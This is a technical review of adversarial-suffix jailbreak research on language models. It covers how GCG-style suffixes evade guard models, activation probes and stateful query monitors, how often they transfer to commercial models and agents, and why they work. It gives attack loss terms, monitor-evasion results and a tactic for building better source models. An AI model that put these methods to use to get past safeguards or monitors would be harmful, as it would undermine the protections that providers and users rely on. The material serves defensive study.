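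A guard model that reads the request also reads the suffix, so an attacker can search for a suffix that fools it. Against the DistilBERT classifier on its own, GCG needed only 12 tokens to hide every harmful request. The *Claudini* results showed that larger guard models are vulnerable too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four prompt-injection detectors with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one layer of protection, because they stop less sophisticated attackers.

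A low false-positive rate doesn't imply that a guard model is hard to fool. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to screen requests. Luna blocked only 0.35% of harmless messages from real users, but two automated attacks got past it on 77% and 80% of 35 harmful requests. The only feedback the attacks received was whether Luna had blocked each query.

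A guard model can detect an attack by checking only the reply, because a successful attack has to produce harmful content whether its suffix is gibberish or good English. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) tested this on 13 chat models, using Llama Guard 3 to check the replies. The guard model cut the attack success rate from 54.4% to 6.1% for suffixes based on random strings, from 64.7% to 8.5% for those based on GCG, and from 76.9% to 17.5% for those from the paper's own method, which look more like ordinary text.

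The guard model blocked 52% to 56% of replies for all three kinds of suffix, which supports the argument that the suffix's appearance doesn't matter. But about 23% of the successful attacks with ordinary-looking suffixes got past it, compared with 11% and 13% for the others. A suffix can still affect the guard model indirectly, through what it makes the chat model write.

Checking replies also wastes computation when the guard model blocks one, because the chat model has already written it. If the user sees the text as the model writes it, the provider must check the reply in stages or delay showing it.

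*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the best result against an adaptive attacker. The attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets and learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a program that checked the model's replies let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Because the program knew which secrets to look for, its task was easier than that of a guard model, which has to recognise harmful content it has never seen before.

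### The model's own activations

A chat model computes activations for every prompt anyway, so a detector that uses them can be very cheap. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activations a₁, a₂ and so on at one layer and computes

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Training on examples of harmful and harmless prompts sets the weights w and the constant b. The detector flags a prompt if its score exceeds a threshold. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that jailbreaks cause subtle, structured changes in activations rather than disrupting them as a whole, so a detector needs examples to learn which changes indicate a jailbreak.

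Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe and three other detectors on four open models and 12 kinds of attack in *Beyond AUROC*. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated set of instructions. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. At that threshold, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' messages, depending on the model.

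They then reset the thresholds using real messages, which lowered MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. The table shows the percentage of attack prompts MTK caught at those thresholds. The second row is for the random-search attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues on 850 requests, and the third is for the same requests without the suffix.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
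|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42.9 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 92.2 |
| Random search | 11.2 | 0.7 | 99.9 | 1.8 |
| Random search, suffix removed | 93.5 | 96.9 | 99.5 | 6.7 |

On both Llama models, the random-search suffix hid requests that MTK would otherwise have caught, although it was not designed to. A windowed perplexity filter did much better on this attack, catching all of the original 500 prompts on three of the models with a false-positive rate of 1% or less. Each method can therefore catch some attacks that the other misses.

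A small change in a detector's threshold can greatly change how many attacks it catches. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of the original random-search prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. With thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

None of the attackers in these tests tried to evade the detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers who knew about such a detector evaded it.

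### Many similar queries

An attacker who searches for a suffix directly on a hidden model sends it many versions of the same prompt. The earliest defences based on this pattern protected image classifiers. They stored a compact description of each query and flagged accounts that sent many near-copies. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that such defences can wrongly flag accounts that send harmless but nearly identical images, such as stills from a security camera, and that an attacker can evade them by spreading the queries over several accounts.

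A provider can instead group similar queries from all its users. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) adds each new query to the most similar existing group, updates that group's average, and uses a language model to check whether the queries together look like an attack. Regrouping all the stored queries each time would be far too slow, because the work grows with the square of their number.

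Sabolić and colleagues added a monitor of this kind to their guard model. Once a group had five queries, a second language model read a sample of them together. If it classified them as harmful, the monitor blocked every later query assigned to that group. The monitor cut the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the attack that Davies and colleagues used on commercial guard models, from 77% to 0%. It cut the success rate of PAIR, which uses a language model to keep rewriting the prompt, from 80% to 9%. But it also raised the share of harmless messages blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%.

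Attackers who adapted to the monitor got past it on 97% to 100% of requests, and on at least 89% when they didn't know which model it used to compare queries. Another attack tried to make the monitor block ordinary users. It raised the false-positive rate by 5.2 percentage points with 250 queries, about 0.1% of the traffic.

Some attacks also end before a monitor has many queries to compare. The five-query searches on GPT-4.1 mini would end just as this monitor first examined the group, and an attacker who found a suffix on an open model may need only one query.

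## How often suffixes transfer between models

A suffix transfers if it was found by searching on one model (the source) and also works on another (the target). A suffix found on an open model must transfer to work on a closed one. Published transfer rates range from zero to over 90%.

### The claim of 2023

Zou and colleagues optimised three universal suffixes, each on 25 requests for 500 steps. They used a pair of Vicuna models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, for two of the suffixes, and those models plus two from another open family, Guanaco, for the third. They then added the suffixes to 388 new requests and sent them to five commercial models. The table shows success rates in per cent.

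| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna suffix, better of two | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
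| Any of these four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row has the highest rates because it counts a request as a success if any of the four strings worked. Attacks on PaLM-2, a Google model, had even more chances to succeed because the researchers checked eight replies to each string. No single 20-token suffix succeeded on more than 47.4% of requests to any of these models. On Claude 2, at least one of the four strings worked on only 8 of the 388 requests.

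The strings also tended to work on the same requests. The three success rates listed for GPT-4 are 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%. If those successes were independent, at least one of the three strings would work on 65% of requests, but the actual figure was 46.9%, even with a fourth string. Joining the suffixes helped on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the longer prompt and replied with a request for clarification.

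The paper's text gives different figures from its table. The introduction reports success rates of "up to 84%" on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The overview of results reports 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and attributes both to suffixes from the Vicuna models alone. The table is the better source because it shows how the researchers counted each success.

These rates may not be the best the method could achieve. The researchers ran every search to the end and kept the suffix with the lowest loss, although transfer in the four-model search had peaked about halfway through.

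### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy tested how well the result held for other targets in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). They repeated the searches on the same Vicuna and Guanaco models, made three suffixes for each combination of these models, and tried them on 13 open models. Six of the 13 had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies.

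The gain from each suffix is the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, with negative results counted as zero. Llama Guard classified the replies. The average gain was zero on three of the preference-trained models: Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-β. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, which had no preference training. But some failed on OpenChat-3.5, which also had none, so the lack of preference training didn't guarantee transfer.

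The researchers then searched for suffixes on the preference-trained models themselves, one at a time and in pairs, but these suffixes didn't transfer consistently either. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa.

The failure of suffixes to transfer between the two Llama-2 models doesn't show whether a suffix that works on one would also work on the other, because the suffixes from the 13-billion-parameter model barely worked on that model itself. They gained only 4 percentage points there, and two of the three produced no harmful replies after 24 hours of searching. The result does show that GCG often fails on such models.

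Another of their experiments is better evidence that the kind of training matters. They took the version of Llama-2-7B without safety training and trained it to imitate the chat model's replies. Without a suffix, it gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five test sets, so it appeared almost as safe as the chat model. But GCG reached high success rates on it within the first few steps, whereas the chat model was much slower and harder to attack. A model can evidently learn to refuse plain requests without learning to resist suffixes. Suffixes from other models also transferred more often to models that had learned to refuse only from example replies, such as Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B, than to preference-trained models.

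### How far the two studies agree

Meade and colleagues say that their results don't contradict those of Zou and colleagues in 2023. They got similar or higher success rates on four open models when they used the same 388 requests and the original judge, which looks for refusal phrases. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 in the meantime, since Zou and colleagues had told the company about the attack before publishing it.

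Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of target models. The 2023 study reported near-perfect success on several open models, but some of these were very easy to attack. Pythia-12B, for example, complied almost every time when simply told to start with "Sure, here's". Meade and colleagues included more models with preference training, and these were the ones that resisted.

Measured transfer rates also depend on how success is judged, and checking for refusal phrases is the more lenient test. The 2023 rates also include requests that succeed without any suffix. Subtracting those makes little difference for GPT-3.5 but lowers every GPT-4 result by 8 percentage points.

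GCG's results vary so much from run to run that average success rates are also much lower than the best ones. Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 search for a universal suffix on Llama-2-7B three times, using refusal phrases to judge success. On new requests, the best suffix succeeded 59.7% of the time and the average was 38.0%, compared with 84% for the single suffix in the original paper. The average is the better measure of how reliably the method works, though an attacker who can test many suffixes will care about the best one.

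The two studies can therefore both be right. Some suffixes transfer to some models, including commercial ones, but a new suffix is unlikely to work on most other models. Meade and colleagues found that GCG doesn't reliably produce suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models, which doesn't rule out that such suffixes exist.

### One source model and one request can be enough

Zou and colleagues used several models and 25 requests because they expected this to make a suffix more general. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found that one model and one request are sometimes enough. They ran 50 GCG searches on a single model, each for a different request, and tried every suffix on all 50 requests and on five open models. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes worked on many requests and several models, but the best ones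 did very well.

When the researchers tried each suffix only on the request it was made for, the attack succeeded on 34% of requests on Llama-2. The best single suffix, tried on all 50 requests, succeeded on 88% of them. Selecting the best suffix also raised the highest transfer rate from 50% to 94% on Vicuna and from 22% to 82% on one version of Mistral-7B. Transfer to Llama-2 and Llama-3 improved but stayed fairly low.

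Part of this comes from selection, because the researchers chose the best suffix for each target using that target's replies to the same 50 requests. An attacker who copied this procedure would need 2,500 queries for each target, not one. Luck doesn't fully explain the result, since some requests still produced better suffixes than others when the researchers repeated the searches with ten random starts.

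Other researchers also found that few suffixes are widely effective. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes 100 GCG suffixes, each made for a different request. One stood out for working on many requests to Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model.

Low loss is a poor guide to which suffixes will work on new requests. In tests on Mistral-7B, *AnchorRep* (2026) found that the most general suffix worked on 93.1% of the 29 requests it was not optimised for. Its loss was 2.04, yet it beat suffixes with much lower losses. Even suffixes from ten-step searches worked on 30% of new requests. The proposed explanation is that a long search fits a suffix too closely to one request, much as the 2023 searches may have fitted theirs too closely to the source models. However, Mistral is an easy target, and the study found that transfer between requests depends strongly on the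 model.

### Searching for suffixes that suppress refusals

Huang and colleagues also changed the loss to favour suffixes that turn off refusal in general. Their method, IRIS, adds a term that penalises activations along the refusal direction:

loss = (1 − β) × target loss + β × Σ (activation along the refusal direction)²

The sum covers the model's layers at the last token of the prompt. The best version used a weight β of 0.75. IRIS also replaces the usual "Sure, here is" target with a reply the source model gave after the researchers removed the refusal direction from its activations.

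On Llama-3, the new loss raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 58%. The same suffixes also transferred better to other open models. Their success rate rose from 12% to 82% on Vicuna and from 8% to 90% on one version of Mistral, but only from 0% to 8% on Llama-2.

The researchers picked the best suffix from Llama-3 using one set of 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. They did the same with AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts from handwritten jailbreaks. They used Llama Guard 2 to judge the replies, and the rates are in per cent.

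| Attack optimised on Llama-3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GCG with IRIS | 86 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 14 | 56 | 60 |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90 | 52 | 76 | 86 |

The 76% for GPT-4o in the paper's summary comes from AutoDAN with IRIS, not from jumbled GCG suffixes. AutoDAN without IRIS already reached 56%, so much of the success comes from its handwritten starting text. An automatically found suffix reached 22% with IRIS. Plain GCG reached only 2% on GPT-4o, even when the attacker could try all 50 suffixes on each request. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, trying all 50 raised GCG's rate from 20% to 70%.

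With AutoDAN, IRIS also transferred to models that reason before answering. It succeeded on 48% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview, 66% to o3-mini and 90% to DeepSeek's reasoning model. Some rates were lower on a different test set, HarmBench, with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. The rate fell from 76% to 56% for GPT-4o and from 52% to 26% for GPT-4.

Cakar and colleagues had almost no success on Llama-2 with a loss based on the refusal direction, but they used this loss instead of a target response, while IRIS uses both. *Don't Say No* (2025) also combines a target response with a penalty on refusals and reports transfer to closed models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some independent support for the approach, finding that suffixes transfer better when they push activations further from the refusal direction.

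### Choosing the suffix more carefully

BOSS, the 2026 method that makes many short searches and favours suffixes that work on the hardest requests, also improved transfer. Xiao and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama-2-7B, tested them on seven other models, and measured success with the HarmBench classifier. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three repetitions.

| Target | GCG | GCG with BOSS |
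|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 79.0 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 72.2 | 86.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 49.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.3 | 80.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.8 | 7.2 |

The Gemini model may be smaller than the table suggests, because the paper's description of the experiment names Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemma-7B resisted nearly every attack, as it had for Meade and colleagues. But adding BOSS to I-GCG, the method that merges several token changes, raised success on Gemma from 7.3% to 26.8%.

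These rates measure the combined effect of the optimised string and a separate instruction. Xiao and colleagues put the string before the request and ended every prompt with an instruction that told the model how to begin its answer. They didn't report success rates for the instruction without the string.

The missing baseline matters most for Gemini. The paper includes six searches without BOSS (three methods on each of two source models), and their suffixes all scored between 41.7% and 47.0% on Gemini. One of these searches, I-GCG on Yi-1.5-9B, reached only 23.5% on its own source model and 15.0% on Vicuna, but 47.0% on Gemini. Such a weak string should have done worse on Gemini if the optimised string had caused most of the successes there. The instruction probably accounts for a large part of the roughly 45% success rate. The improvement from BOSS is better evidence of transfer, and it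 was 3.5 to 12.5 percentage points with Llama-2 as the source.

Suffixes also transferred much better from Llama-2 to Yi than from Yi to Llama-2. GCG suffixes from Llama-2 succeeded on 49.8% of requests to Yi, but suffixes from Yi succeeded on only 6.5% of requests to Llama-2, or 17.0% with BOSS. The figures for suffixes from Yi are less certain because the caption describes their standard deviations as placeholders.

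### Before or after the request

An attacker can sometimes improve transfer by moving the string from the end of the request to the front. Eddoubi and colleagues ran a separate GCG search for each of 100 requests on five open models and tried each suffix on the other four. They then tried the same strings at the front of the request. Each cell of the table gives the success rate in per cent with the string at the end, followed by the rate when success in either position counts.

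| Source | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | – | 0 → 0 | 33 → 39 | 0 → 0 | 25 → 61 |
| Qwen2.5 | 19 → 27 | – | 34 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 15 → 52 |
| Mistral | 11 → 13 | 1 → 1 | – | 0 → 0 | 19 → 63 |
| Llama-2 | 20 → 25 | 4 → 5 | 44 → 59 | – | 24 → 73 |
| Vicuna | 10 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 34 → 44 | 0 → 0 | – |

Suffixes from Llama-2 worked on 24% of requests to Vicuna when placed at the end, and on 73% when the attacker tried both the end and the front. A second try would raise the rate anyway, but only to 42% if the two tries were independent. To reach 73%, the strings must have worked at the front on at least 49% of requests, about twice the rate at the end, where the search had optimised them. Moving the strings helped much less on Mistral and DeepSeek, and hardly at all on Qwen2.5 and Llama-2.

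Placing strings at the front during the search didn't consistently improve transfer. Strings from Qwen2.5 did better on Mistral when the search had placed them at the front, at 56% instead of 43%, but those from Llama-2 did worse, at 43% instead of 59%. Both comparisons count a success with the string in either position.

Llama-2 was the hardest target and, on the whole, the best source. No suffix from another model worked on it in either position, but its own suffixes had the highest transfer rate to three of the other four models. This fits the results from Yi. A suffix that works on a well-defended model has overcome stronger defenses than one from a weak model, so it may also work on weaker models.

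The success rates of zero for Llama-2 come from tests that tried one suffix per request. *SALSA* succeeded on Llama-2-13B with many tries per request, and this also counts as transfer because it trained its suffix generator on suffixes from Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. Transferred suffixes can therefore work on Llama-2, but an attacker may need to try many of them.

### Diffusion language models

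Diffusion language models fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, so the first word of a reply can depend on words that come later. This could make a target such as "Sure, here is" less useful, because those opening words don't commit the model to an answer as they do when it writes from left to right.

In *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, Neyroud and Corley (2026) tried the attack on LLaDA, an open diffusion model, using 50 requests that it had refused. In one attack, they searched for a suffix on LLaDA itself. In another, they started with a suffix optimised on Qwen 2.5, a conventional model, and continued the search on LLaDA. Both attacks largely failed and often produced repetitive or meaningless replies. Changing a few words of the request worked much better, though this can also change what the request asks for.

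It is too early to conclude that diffusion models resist suffixes. The search on LLaDA tested about 1,900 candidates, less than 1% of the number in a standard GCG run. The loss was also unreliable because the program has to estimate it from random samples. In one example, the only successful prompt had the third-worst loss of ten. The main tests used a version of LLaDA that wasn't trained to follow instructions. The researchers also tried the attacks on the instruction-trained version, where they were "overwhelmingly unsuccessful". The search started from Qwen's suffixes and then continued on LLaDA, so the experiment gives no separate transfer rate.

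### Newer commercial models

Many papers still use old commercial models to demonstrate transfer. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-3.5 as its example, and *SALSA* used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. *SlotGCG* (2026), which optimises both the tokens and where in the request to insert them, included Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reports that strings found on Vicuna-7B transferred at rates similar to or higher than those of the 2023 suffixes.

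The clearest results on newer models come from prompt injection attacks on AI agents. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG on Qwen3-4B to optimise 15 tokens before and 15 after an instruction hidden in text that the agent reads. They selected 20 pairs of user tasks and hidden instructions for which the attack had worked on that model. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the hidden instruction, for example by sending an email.

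| Target | Separate strings, % | Universal string, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The strings kept much of their effect within the Qwen family, even on a model almost 60 times larger, but lost nearly all of it on models from other companies. The transfer within Qwen shows that the failure between the two Llama-2 models isn't a general rule. The Qwen test also used only pairs that had worked on the source model, which avoids a problem with the Llama-2 test, where many suffixes had failed even on the source.

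Poor transfer only partly explains the low rates on GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues also attacked GPT-5 directly with Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which uses a language model to rewrite the hidden instruction after each failure. This attack succeeded only 4.7% of the time on the full set of 80 pairs. Resistance to hidden instructions may differ from resistance to harmful requests from a user, so we can't infer from these rates how often the same models would answer a harmful request that includes a transferred suffix.

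None of these transfer studies tested a model newer than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence on suffixes that make a model answer harmful requests is even older, and most of it concerns GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. How often such suffixes would transfer to the strongest models of late 2026 is unknown.

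## Why some suffixes transfer and others do not

GCG optimizes a suffix using only the source model, so it can't adjust the suffix to any other model. If the suffix transfers anyway, both models must share the weakness it exploits. Researchers have looked for that weakness by studying the models' activations, how a suffix takes over attention, and how similarly two models represent ordinary text. Others attribute failed transfer to the search itself, which may tie a suffix to its source model by requiring an exact target response.

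Several of these experiments test whether a suffix made for one request also works on other requests to the same model. Working across requests may be related to transferring between models, since a few of Huang and colleagues' suffixes did both, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

### Pushing activations away from refusal

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Researchers usually measure it at one layer and at the last token of the prompt. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it mostly stops refusals. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used it to define three quantities in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. Let r be the refusal direction, a the activation for a request alone, and b the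 activation for the same request with a suffix. A dot between two lists of numbers means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products.

refusal connectivity = a · r

suffix push = a · r − b · r

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (b − a) at right angles to r

Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the activations for harmful requests average (5, 1) and those for harmless requests average (1, 1). The refusal direction then points along the first axis, and if we scale it to length 1, a · r is the first number in the activation. A request with activation (5, 1) has a refusal connectivity of 5.

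One suffix moves this request to (1, 4), with a push of 4 and an orthogonal shift of 3. The request is now level with the harmless ones on the refusal axis. Another moves it to (4, 5), with a push of 1 and a shift of 4. The activation has changed a lot, but the model will probably still refuse. A request that started at 8 on the refusal axis would still be at 4 after a push of 4, so it would be harder to attack.

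Ball, Hasrati and colleagues ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 JailbreakBench requests for Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for. A language model judged the replies, and a person who checked 2,000 of its judgments agreed with 98.65% of them.

They then used a regression to estimate how each quantity changes the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures. The regression accounted for some requests being easier than others and some suffixes being stronger. The table converts its coefficients into multipliers. Each figure is the number by which the odds are multiplied when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages.

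| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | × 21 | × 32 | × 37 | × 2.9 |
| Refusal connectivity | × 0.28 | × 0.008 | × 0.25 | × 0.84 (not significant) |
| Orthogonal shift | × 1.3 | × 0.46 | × 0.76 | × 1.7 |

If a suffix had a 1% chance of working on a request to Qwen, increasing its push by one standard deviation would raise that chance to about 18%. Push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where the request mattered more. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, positive on two models and negative on the other two.

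Refusal connectivity had a clear effect on three models in this analysis, but when the researchers tested it alone, it mattered only on Vicuna. This is probably because requests with a high starting value have further to fall and so tend to get larger pushes, which hides the disadvantage of starting high. Connectivity minus push is the activation's final value, which may be what matters.

The quantities and their interactions explained 69% of the variation in success on Qwen, 59% on Llama-2 and 50% on Vicuna, but only 19% on Llama 3.2. On Llama 3.2, therefore, whether a suffix works on a new request depends mostly on other factors.

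Suffixes transferred slightly better between questions with similar meanings, such as one about rain and one about snow. When similarity was measured with a separate language model, an increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of transfer by at most 25%. Similarity in the attacked model's own activations had a larger effect, nearly doubling the odds on Qwen and Llama-2, but it still explained less than 5% of the variation on any model.

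The researchers tested transfer between models by trying Llama 3.2's suffixes on Qwen and Qwen's on Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2's suffixes transferred better, although it was the smaller model. Similarly, Llama-2's suffixes worked better on Yi than Yi's did on Llama-2. Push and connectivity again predicted which of Llama 3.2's suffixes would work on Qwen. Too few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 for any effect to be significant in the regression.

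These findings are correlational, so the researchers also tried changing the quantities. They had Vicuna write ten versions of each request, some more aligned with the refusal direction than others. The more aligned versions were only slightly harder to attack, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Some versions also put the request in a hypothetical scenario, which could affect the reply for other reasons.

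They also added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded a larger push on Llama 3.2. The best of six weights raised success across requests from 1.38% to 2.14%, but two of the others lowered it below the starting rate. Rewarding the orthogonal shift raised success from 1.45% to 2.65% at best, or from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 attempts. The gains are in the predicted direction, but choosing the best weight after seeing the results exaggerates them, and nearly all attempts still failed.

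IRIS, Huang and colleagues' attack on the refusal direction, improved transfer much more, which is better evidence that the push matters. But IRIS also changed the target response, so the gains can't all be attributed to the push.

### Taking over the model's attention

Attention is the part of a language model that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the user's message, chat software adds a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, and the model chooses the first word of its reply at the last of these. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that GCG suffixes take up an unusually large share of the attention at these marker tokens.

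The researchers made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

The researchers then took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one part of the later text at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked attention to the marker tokens, but only occasional attacks failed when they blocked attention to the opening words of the reply. The suffix does more than make the model say "Sure", because even when the researchers wrote the compliant opening themselves, blocking attention to the marker tokens still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes.

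The reverse test used 300 pairs, each containing one failed and one successful attack on the same request. The researchers copied the attention output at the marker tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

To measure how far a suffix controls this output, they defined a dominance score:

dominance = (suffix's contribution · total output) / (total output · total output)

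The contributions of all tokens add up to the total attention output, so their scores add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix scores 12/16 = 0.75 and the request scores 4/16 = 0.25.

In the upper half of Gemma's layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten instructions to cooperate. In some layers, almost all of the output came from the suffix rather than the request.

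More universal suffixes, meaning those that worked on a larger share of requests, tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, so there were many exceptions, but the most universal suffixes all had very high dominance scores. The pattern also held among failed attacks, which suggests that dominance isn't just a by-product of success.

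Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by adding a term to GCG's loss that rewarded attention to the suffix. The average suffix's success rate rose from 11.2% to 20.9% of requests on Gemma, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

They also tried the opposite as a defence. While the model reads a prompt, the program finds the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the marker tokens and cuts them to a tenth of their size. It does this for every message, so it doesn't have to recognise a suffix. The table shows success rates for GCG prompts and the percentage-point change in two tests of ordinary ability.

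| Model | Without the defence | With the defence | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 | −1.6 |

The paper's text describes the reduction as up to tenfold, but these figures give 2.5 to 6.4 times. The suffixes were ordinary GCG suffixes, made without the defence in place. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for suffixes that spread their influence over more of the attention, but nobody knows yet how well that would work.

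These results cover different requests to the same model. A suffix that dominates attention in Gemma might not do so in Llama, which has different weights.

### Models with similar representations

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested transfer between 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with half a billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers combined each of 313 harmful requests with each of 33 types of jailbreak to make 10,329 adversarial prompts. A judge scored each model's ten replies to a prompt from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on a source model was its average score, and it succeeded on a target model if its best score was at least 0.5.

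To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the activations four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations, its "neighbours". Each instruction and one of its neighbours form a link, and the similarity of the models is

similarity = links found in both models / links found in either model

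If the measure uses three neighbours per question, a question about rain might lie closest to questions about snow, wind and clouds in one model, and about snow, wind and umbrellas in the other. Two of the four different neighbours appear in both lists, so the similarity for that question is 0.5. The measure works for models with activations of different sizes because it compares only the lists of neighbours.

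For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model. Their score is the chance that a prompt that works on the target was stronger on the source than one that fails on the target, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They count 380 pairs, but they averaged the two directions, which leaves 190 separate values.

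No pair of very similar models had a low score, although some dissimilar pairs had high ones. Similarity and score were most closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Only six of the 20 models are that large, so this finding rests on 15 pairs, and some of those pairs are close relatives because three of the six models are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The score also measures only whether the strongest prompts on one model are the ones that work on the other, not how many work.

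Similar models often share a developer, training data and safety methods, any of which might explain the transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar by training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from another family, using the teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing, and never sent the teacher any harmful requests.

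In three pairs of models, they trained one model, the student, to imitate the other, the teacher. Similarity grew most when Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, rising from 0.28 to 0.42. For the average instruction, the number of its 100 neighbours that the two models shared rose from about 44 to about 59. In all three pairs, prompts that were strong on the student after training worked better on the teacher than prompts that were strong on the student before training.

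This supports a causal link, but similarity and transfer did not rise in step during training, and extra training also changes the student in other ways. A student trained to imitate a third model would have been a useful comparison. Either way, an attacker could collect harmless replies from a closed model without arousing suspicion and use them to build a better source model.

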